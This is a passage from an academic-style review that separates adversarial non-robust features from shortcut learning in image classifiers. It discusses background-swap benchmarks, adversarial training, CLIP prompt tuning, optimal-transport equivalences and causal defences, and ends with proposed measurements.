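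ObjectNet also changes more than the background. It varies viewpoint and rotation, which Moayeri and colleagues count as shortcuts because neither determines what an object is. But a chair photographed from above has a different outline, so changing the viewpoint also changes the shape that a network is supposed to recognise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) add in *ImageNet-E* that ObjectNet's pictures come from a different source, which makes it hard to tell what causes a drop in accuracy.

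### Changing one thing at a time

To separate these causes, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to edit 4,352 ImageNet pictures of animals. They changed either the background or the object's size, position or direction, and tried to leave the rest as it was. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two ResNet-50s lost. Before the edits, the standard network's accuracy on these pictures was 92.7% and the adversarially trained network's was 82.0%.

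| Change | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| Random background | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| Background generated to mislead a classifier | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Object reduced to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 25.5 |
| Random direction | 25.1 | 32.0 |

The adversarially trained network lost only 2 points more accuracy on random backgrounds, and it lost less on simpler backgrounds. The gap between the networks was much wider when the object rotated and the background stayed the same, so rotation alone might explain a good part of the ObjectNet result.

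Lower accuracy could also explain the result for random backgrounds. If these backgrounds made the pictures equally harder for both networks, the model of skill and difficulty predicts that the adversarially trained one would lose about 21 points, more than the 15 it lost. CLIP without fine-tuning, a less accurate model with no adversarial training, dropped 20.1 points from 80.0% on the same backgrounds. CLIP differs from a ResNet-50 in many other ways, but its result shows that a 15-point loss from this starting accuracy is not unusual.

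In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) generated more drastic backgrounds. They outlined each object automatically, kept it unchanged, and used a diffusion model to fill in a new background from a written description. Some descriptions named the object's class, so the new background usually suited it. Others specified textures or bright colours. The adversarially trained networks come from the same public collection that Moayeri and colleagues used.

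| Network | Original picture | Background from class name | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 98.5% | 96.7% | 85.5% |
| Standard ViT-T (a small vision transformer) | 95.5% | 90.5% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 94.3% | 90.7% | 64.9% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 2 | 91.1% | 88.6% | 59.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 4 | 80.9% | 80.2% | 48.0% |

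At first, this looks like strong confirmation. Weak ℓ2 training lowered accuracy on the original pictures by only 4 points, but the drop on textured backgrounds grew from 13 points to 29. With backgrounds that suit the class, the network with a budget of 4 lost less than a point.

But the small transformer, which had no adversarial training, lost 31 points. If textures made the pictures as much harder for every network as they did for the standard ResNet-50, the ℓ2 networks with budgets of 0.5 and 4 would score 68% and 41%. The first did slightly worse and the second did better. This calculation is rough, particularly because Malik and colleagues selected pictures that seven standard models, including this ResNet-50, mostly classified correctly. The selection inflates the ResNet-50's starting score and may exaggerate its loss from texture. If that loss were smaller, the adversarially trained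 networks would look worse by comparison.

Textured backgrounds can also mislead a network that has never learned to use the background as a shortcut. A bold pattern adds strong low-frequency content to the picture, and adversarial training can make networks more sensitive to it. Backgrounds made from class names may instead make the pictures easier to classify by adding extra hints. CLIP models' average accuracy rose from 77.4% on the original pictures to 81.6% on pictures with these backgrounds.

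The difference between norms also appears here. The network with an ℓ2 budget of 2 has ordinary accuracy 1.8 points higher than the one with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but it scores 1.3 points lower on textured backgrounds, so lower ordinary accuracy cannot explain the drop. Malik and colleagues took their networks from the same collection as Moayeri and colleagues, so this result repeats the earlier test with new pictures but not with newly trained networks.

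A broader comparison gives reason for caution about all these corrections. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, but did not swap backgrounds. Accuracy under attack did not correlate with accuracy on most other tests, and adversarially trained networks often followed different trends from the rest. If the two groups also follow different trends when backgrounds are swapped, a rule fitted to standard networks may predict the wrong score for an adversarially trained one, even after allowing for its lower accuracy.

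Different kinds of adversarial training may also differ in their effect on backgrounds. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, studied a version that also uses inverse attacks, small changes to a picture that make a network more confident in the correct label. The network learns to treat attacked pictures more like these easier ones. As the inverse attacks grew stronger, maps of the regions that influenced the network overlapped more with the background, and the increase was larger than after ordinary adversarial training. The comparison includes no standard network, so it shows a difference between methods of adversarial training, not the effect of adversarial training as a whole.

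Luo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from 50 pictures of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell for many classes but stayed about the same or rose for others. A background can therefore be useful or misleading depending on the class, and averaging the accuracy gap over all classes can hide both effects. In response, they developed a method that estimates whether the background helps in each picture and corrects only for the harmful part.

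### A shortcut that helps against attacks

The experiments so far measure how much attack-resistant networks rely on shortcuts. Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether adding a shortcut improves resistance. They raised either the red or the green values of every CIFAR-10 picture by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the strongest version, 95% of the pictures from the first five classes got the red shift and 95% from the other five got the green one. In the weakest, the colour shift was unrelated to the class. They trained standard ResNet-18s on these versions and attacked each network on test pictures with the same link between colour and class as its training pictures.

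The stronger link raised ordinary accuracy a little, as expected, and the advantage was up to four times as large under attack. A shift of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, so an attacker who can change each value by only a few steps cannot turn a red picture green. The classifier can still use the colour to narrow the answer to five likely classes, which makes it harder for the attacker to push the answer into the other five. Making the pictures brighter or darker instead of redder or greener had the same effect.

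Moayeri and colleagues found something similar with real backgrounds. They trained their networks further on ImageNet-9 pictures with either informative, same-class backgrounds or random ones, then attacked each network on the same kind of test picture. The networks trained with same-class backgrounds were more accurate, and their advantage was nearly always larger under attack.

These results contradict the claim that relying on shortcuts generally causes adversarial vulnerability. Some shortcuts may well cause it, such as a faint scanner trace that a small attack can forge, but a large and visible shortcut can protect the classifier. The protection lasts only while the shortcut still predicts the class. In the colour experiment, every test picture came from a source with the same link as the training data. A developer who measured accuracy under attack on such pictures would see an improvement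 and have no warning that the classifier depended on the colour.

### Vision-language models

In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) reported a related problem in CLIP. CLIP compares a picture with text, usually a short phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with adjustable numbers and trains only those numbers, which takes much less computation than training the whole model. Adversarial prompt tuning trains them on pictures altered to fool the model.

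Chen and colleagues split the classes in each of 11 datasets into two groups. They tuned the prompts on 16 pictures per class from the first group and tested them on both groups. The table gives average accuracies, with an ℓ∞ attack budget of 4/255. The first row is a CLIP model that had already been adversarially fine-tuned with TeCoA and uses hand-written prompts.

| Prompts | Seen classes | Seen, attacked | New classes | New, attacked |
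|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% |
| Adversarially tuned | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| Tuned with decoys | 60.0% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 15.7% |

Adversarial tuning nearly doubled accuracy under attack on seen classes but lowered it by about a third on new ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcuts. They illustrate this with an artificial example that has two features, a shortcut and a meaningful one, in which the shortcut separates the seen classes by twice as much. Adversarial tuning makes the model rely mainly on the larger feature, here the shortcut, as in the theory of ℓ∞ training on ordinary classifiers. When the shortcut reverses for the new classes, accuracy under attack falls to zero.

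Chen and colleagues suggest, though, that the prompts in the real models learn to use patterns in the attacks on the seen classes as a shortcut, rather than the background. This test also differs from showing a classifier a cow on a beach, because the labels change. A sound feature for telling cats from dogs may still be useless for telling cars from aeroplanes.

Much of the damage occurs without an attack. Accuracy on unattacked pictures of new classes fell from 42.2% with the hand-written prompts to 30.1% with the tuned ones. When attacked, the hand-written prompts kept 38% of their accuracy on new classes and the tuned ones kept 36%, so accuracy under attack fell almost in proportion to ordinary accuracy. The tuned prompts may fit the seen classes too closely. A comparison with prompts tuned on unattacked pictures would show how much of the drop comes from tuning on attacked ones.

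The remedy gives the shortcut explanation some support. Chen and colleagues train extra "decoy" prompts to classify attacked pictures while staying unlike the hand-written prompts, so that the decoys pick up shortcuts. They then push the real prompt away from the decoys and keep it close to the hand-written wording. With both measures, accuracy under attack on new classes recovered to 15.7%, slightly below that of the hand-written prompts. It was 13.2% without the push away from the decoys and 12.5% without the tie to the hand-written wording. Avoiding what the decoys had learned therefore helped, but so did the ordinary precaution of staying close to a prompt that already worked.

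## Where the two ideas are treated as one

Researchers often write about non-robust features and shortcuts as a single problem. The best argument for doing so is that classifiers learn both for the same reason.

### The case for a single problem

In 2019, two researchers known for their work on noisy and corrupted images published a reply to Ilyas and colleagues. They called the hypothesis of non-robust features a special case of what people who study distribution shift already accepted, that models fail on new data because they rely on superficial correlations in the training data. On this view, an attack is the worst case of a change in the data, and adversarial examples need no separate explanation.

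Their main evidence was an experiment that Yin and colleagues also describe. It removed all but the finest waves from ImageNet pictures, then trained and tested networks on what was left. A person sees almost nothing in these pictures unless their contrast is boosted, but the networks labelled about half of them correctly. With the opposite filter, which leaves little more than blobs of colour, networks still labelled over 30% correctly. Yin and colleagues also mention a set of handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel reveals the label. A network can do very well on such data by relying on that pixel, but it fails when the pixel is removed. They suggest that models lack robustness simply because nothing in their training favours it.

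This is a convincing explanation of why classifiers learn both kinds of pattern, but it is less useful for predicting when each kind will fail. In the filter experiment, networks were trained and tested on images from the same source, so the results show that invisible patterns predict ImageNet labels, but not that the patterns would stop working on photographs from elsewhere or that a tiny change could reverse them.

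The two critics did not expect one method to fix every failure either. They noted that adversarial training makes networks worse in fog, although Yin and colleagues report the drop they quoted, from 85.7% to 55.3%, for reduced contrast. The critics concluded that adversarially trained networks merely rely on other superficial patterns, and that researchers should test models on many more kinds of change.

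Ilyas and colleagues agreed with that advice and welcomed the high-frequency result. But they described their subject as the mismatch between models and people, since networks rely on patterns that people cannot perceive. They wrote that any other kind of useful but incomprehensible feature would support their thesis. The grass behind a cow would not support it, because anyone can see the grass and understand why it goes with cows.

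### An attack as a distribution shift

The claim that an attack is a kind of distribution shift can be stated exactly. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, compare two adversaries. One moves each picture by at most ε. The other keeps the label proportions the same but replaces the distribution of pictures within each label with one at most ε away.

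The distance in question is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. To compute it, we pair the pictures of one distribution with the pictures of the other so that the pairing uses up both exactly, and note how far apart the worst-matched pair is. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest value we can get for that worst pair by choosing the pairing well. Pydi and Jog prove that the two adversaries do equal damage to any given model:

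E_P[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)] = max over Q within ε of P of E_Q[L(x, y)].

The left side is the average loss under attack, and the right side is the average loss on the worst distribution within reach. (Strictly, the maximum on the right may only be approached.) The proof goes in both directions:

1. An attack pairs every picture with its altered copy, and no copy is more than ε from its original. The altered pictures therefore form a distribution within reach.
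2. Any distribution within reach comes with a pairing in which no two partners are more than ε apart. An attacker can use this pairing as a set of instructions for turning each picture into its partner, choosing at random if there are several.

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the same equality and uses it to connect adversarial training with methods that optimize for the worst distribution in a chosen set.

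So every attack is a distribution shift, but a shift need not be an attack. The earlier worked example contains both kinds of shift. The scanner trace is 900 numbers whose mean is 0.1y at the training hospital and −0.1y at the new one. Every number moves by 0.2, so the two hospitals are 0.2 apart under the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 would have produced the same data as the new hospital, which is why the trace's accuracy was 0.13% in both tests.

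The background agrees with the label in 95% of pictures at the old source and 50% at the new one. No single picture at the new source has to look strange, since the old source also had cows on beaches, only fewer of them. But any pairing of old pictures with new ones must match many pictures whose background fits the label with pictures whose background doesn't. Even in the best pairing, some partners are about 5.3 apart, 26 times the attacker's budget.

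A defender could try to cover this shift by raising the budget to 5.3. But that budget would also let the attacker move the mean of the shape feature from 3 to −2.3, and a classifier that relies on shape would then be correct about 1% of the time. A defender who prepares for every distribution within that budget must therefore prepare for some in which the core feature indicates the wrong class.

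*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes this drawback in general terms. Preparing for the worst shift in a set wastes nothing if that shift occurs. Otherwise, there is a gap between the worst loss in the set and the loss on the data that actually arrives, and some of the preparation is wasted on protection the model didn't need. According to the paper, real shifts often differ from the worst one.

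Pydi and Jog also consider distances that average over the pairs instead of taking only the worst one. An adversary limited to an average distance of ε can leave 99% of the pictures unchanged and move the remaining 1% by 100 times ε. Such a limit is closer to how natural data changes, but the comparison still fails here because the old and new backgrounds are 2.7 apart even by the average distance.

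### Four ways of merging the ideas

Some of the confusion comes from the word "spurious". In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers and recorded the objections to spurious correlations in each, counting a paper more than once if it contained several.

| What is wrong with the correlation | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 |
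| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 |
| It can cause harm | 80 |
| A person would not use it | 53 |
| It is not causal | 12 |

The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues study are spurious in the sense that people don't use them. Whether these features also stop working on new data is a separate question, which has to be tested on new data. The two senses of "spurious" are easy to confuse, particularly because, as Bell and Wang found, researchers who worry about new data rarely specify which data they mean.

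In *Predicting with High Correlation Features*, Arpit, Xiong and Socher (2019) use the phrase "spurious (non-robust) features" and give the desert behind a camel as an example. Adversarial training discourages non-robust features, so if "spurious" and "non-robust" meant the same thing, it should stop a network from relying on the desert.

Their own experiment suggests otherwise. They coloured handwritten digits and their backgrounds so that colour helped to predict the label, and drew new colours independently for the test digits. They tried twelve settings of adversarial training, with ℓ∞ budgets between 8/255 and 20/255, but the networks still overfitted to colour. In a typical run, accuracy was close to 100% on held-out digits with the training colours and close to chance on the recoloured ones. We should expect this, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 20 brightness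 steps cannot turn a strong red into green.

Another method in the same study, which was not designed to defend against attacks, did much better. It penalises a network if its early features vary a lot among pictures of the same class. It reached 96.9% on the recoloured digits, though it had some help because the researchers used those digits to decide when to stop training.

Arpit and colleagues also use "non-robust" in a third sense. In their mathematical model, a feature is non-robust if it agrees with the label only about half the time. By that standard, the background in the worked example is robust, because it agrees with the label 95% of the time.

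Looser versions of the same habit are still common. Wang and colleagues, who otherwise keep attacks and shifts apart in their analysis, call backgrounds and image artefacts "non-robust attributes". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, write that shortcuts are hard to diagnose because models may use non-robust features that people cannot notice. That is true of an invisible scanner trace, but people can easily see a pasture, which can also be a shortcut.

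Li and colleagues list adversarial brittleness as one of three definitions of a shortcut and credit it to Ilyas and colleagues. But Ilyas and colleagues' definitions include no second source of data on which a shortcut could fail.

Li and colleagues add that shortcuts under all three definitions are easy to learn, and that a network that learned only shortcuts could not solve the underlying task in general. The experiment with relabelled pictures fits the second property badly, because networks that had learned mainly from non-robust features still did far better than chance on unaltered pictures, even in a reproduced test set. A reader who accepts the third definition may also count every successful attack as shortcut learning, although Nakkiran built attacks that exploit no useful feature.

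One of Li and colleagues' own results is a reason to keep the definitions separate. When they added strong random noise to coloured digits, their network relied more on colour. Ford and colleagues had found that training on noise makes networks harder to attack. If that also holds for the coloured digits, the noise made the network both harder to attack and more dependent on a shortcut.

*Natural Jammers*, by Zhang and colleagues, treats a test for non-robust features as a test for shortcuts. It uses the name "Spurious Set" for the pictures that a standard network labels correctly and an adversarially trained one does not, and describes this as the classic case of shortcut use. But all the pictures are ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the procedure doesn't test whether the standard network's features fail on pictures from another source.

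A picture of a cow on a beach shows how the name "Spurious Set" could mislead. The standard network might recognise the cow by the fine texture of its hide, which is a core feature. The adversarially trained network is less sensitive to fine texture and may depend more on the background, so it might misclassify the picture because of the sand. The picture would then land in the Spurious Set because only the adversarially trained network relied on the shortcut.

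**Calling stable features robust.** In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) imagine an ideal source in which every background appears equally often with every label, so that there are as many cows in deserts as in pastures. They define robust features as a minimal sufficient statistic at this source, the most compact summary of a picture that keeps all the picture's information about its label. A model's representation contains spurious features if it can't be fully determined from this summary. For example, a representation that records whether a horse is on a racetrack or a beach contains spurious features, because knowing that the picture shows a horse doesn't settle where the horse is.

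This definition does not involve an attacker. In the worked example, once the background is uninformative, the summary is the best weighted sum of the shape and the faint texture. Zhou and colleagues would have to call this sum robust, but it is right only 44% of the time under the ℓ∞ attack of 0.2.

This use of "robust" is reasonable, but it makes results easy to misread. Zhou and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for accuracy on the group of pictures the model classifies worst, such as cows in deserts, while papers on attacks use the same phrase for accuracy under attack. The remedies also differ. Zhou and colleagues start from a method that gives more weight in training to whichever group the model currently handles worst. They show that it can fail when the groups mix different backgrounds, because raising the weight of a whole group may weaken one false link and strengthen another. This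 problem can occur without any change to the pixels, and perturbing them would not obviously help.

The usage has lasted. The full title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) goes on to list "Group-Distributional non-robustness" as another name for the same family of failures. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it.)

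### Causal accounts of adversarial vulnerability

Some researchers argue that classifiers are vulnerable to attack because of spurious correlations. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) divide the causes of a picture into content, which determines the label, and style, which covers everything else. They reason that a small perturbation must work through style because it doesn't change what people see.

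In their causal diagram, style and content are independent but become related once the picture is known. Suppose a dark blob in a photograph could be a cat nearby or a cow far away. The camera's distance doesn't depend on which animal is there, but someone who sees the blob and learns the distance can tell which animal it is. A network that has learned such relations depends on them, and an attacker can exploit that.

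This correlation differs from the one between grass and cows, because grass by itself predicts "cow" on average over the training data, while style by itself predicts nothing about the label in the diagram. The *CausalAdv* argument could therefore be entirely right about attacks without implying anything about backgrounds.

Its first step, that an imperceptible feature is non-causal, is also open to doubt. A person may not notice a change to the faint texture of an animal's coat, but the animal causes that texture, and the texture goes with the class wherever the animal is photographed. The success of the resulting defence doesn't settle the matter either, because, as the researchers note, the defence is closely related to existing forms of adversarial training.

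Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, blame backgrounds, colours and camera angles for adversarial vulnerability. They assume that style is non-robust and content is robust. In their example of a dog on grass, the dog is the content and the grass is part of the style. Their method adds random noise to a network's internal features and trains the network so that its estimated response to the content stays the same under different noise. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits.

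| Network | Unaltered digits | Attacked digits (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| The earlier method they build on | 98.7% | 41.8% |
| Their method | 98.9% | 53.7% |
| Adversarial training | 93.9% | 69.8% |

The method clearly helps. But an undefended network got every attacked digit wrong even though these digits are white strokes on plain black, so the background did not make it vulnerable.

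Later causal defences leave the same question open. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to separate the factors that cause the label from those that don't, and classifies using only the causal factors. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 86.4% across several unseen attacks. That is a strong result for a defence, but a test under attack can't show whether the discarded factors would have failed on pictures from another source. *CausAdv* (2024) notes that many causal defences have no results on ImageNet or other large datasets, where backgrounds vary far more.

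Experiments by Moayeri and colleagues look like direct evidence against the causal accounts. Adversarial training often increased reliance on backgrounds, and a colour shift correlated with the class made networks harder to attack. If spurious correlations caused vulnerability, both results should have been the opposite.

A defender of the causal view can reply that there are different kinds of shortcuts, drawing on the observation in *CausalAdv* that attacks hardly ever change style drastically because they have to stay imperceptible. The correlations that matter for attacks would then be those that a tiny change can alter, such as a scanner trace, and not a red tint over the whole picture.

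I think this reply works, because no experiment on large, visible shortcuts can refute it, but it leaves little of the original claim.

The narrower claim is that some spurious correlations account for some of a classifier's vulnerability to attacks. Unlike the broader claim, it does not imply that a classifier that no longer relies on grass will resist attacks, or that one trained to resist attacks will recognize a cow on a beach. It also does not cover non-robust core features, such as an animal's whiskers, which an attacker can exploit even though they are not spurious.

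### What to measure before using either name

Most of these mix-ups would disappear if papers reported a few measurements for the feature they are naming.

| Claim | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The feature is useful | How well it goes with the label on unaltered, held-out pictures from the training source |
| It is non-robust | The same quantity after the worst allowed change to each picture, with the norm and budget stated |
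| It is a shortcut | The same quantity on pictures from a named second source, where the intended rule still holds and nobody has altered the pictures to fool a model |
| A particular model relies on it | How the model's answers change when this feature changes and the rest of the picture stays the same |

A feature is both non-robust and a shortcut only if it passes all of the first three tests. A network's poor performance both under attack and at a new hospital is not enough to show that one feature is both, because different features may be responsible.

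A successful attack on a network is not enough to show that the altered pattern is a non-robust feature, as Nakkiran's attacks demonstrate. The researcher also has to show that the pattern predicts the label, for instance by repeating the relabelling experiment. Similarly, a drop in accuracy at the second source is not enough to show that the network relied on a shortcut, since the new pictures may be harder.

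The last measurement matters because a pattern can exist in the data without a model using it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reserves the word "shortcut" for spurious correlations that a model bases its decisions on. One way to check is to edit a picture until the classifier changes its answer, then look at what the edit changed. *Reproducibility study* gives the example of a smile classifier. If the edited face is now smiling, the classifier probably relies on the mouth. If the face is the same but a watermark has become stronger, the classifier may be relying on the watermark. The edit has to change something recognisable, because an adversarial perturbation would also flip the answer and might look like random noise.

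Relying somewhat on a shortcut can be correct given the training data, as in the model of Wang and Wang. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how much more closely a model's answers follow the shortcut than the core feature, and subtract the same quantity for the optimal classifier. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means the model relies on the shortcut more than the data justifies. In one of their examples it was 0.53. A study of whether adversarial training changes this reliance would also need to compare against a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy.

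Two studies each provide about half of the evidence needed to show that a feature is both non-robust and a shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues showed that JPEG traces can act as a shortcut when compression correlates with the class, but an experiment would still have to test whether an attacker with a budget of, say, 2/255 can forge the trace of one compression setting on a picture saved with another. Mouton and colleagues showed that chest X-rays contain useful non-robust features. Showing that these are also shortcuts would require X-rays from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data.
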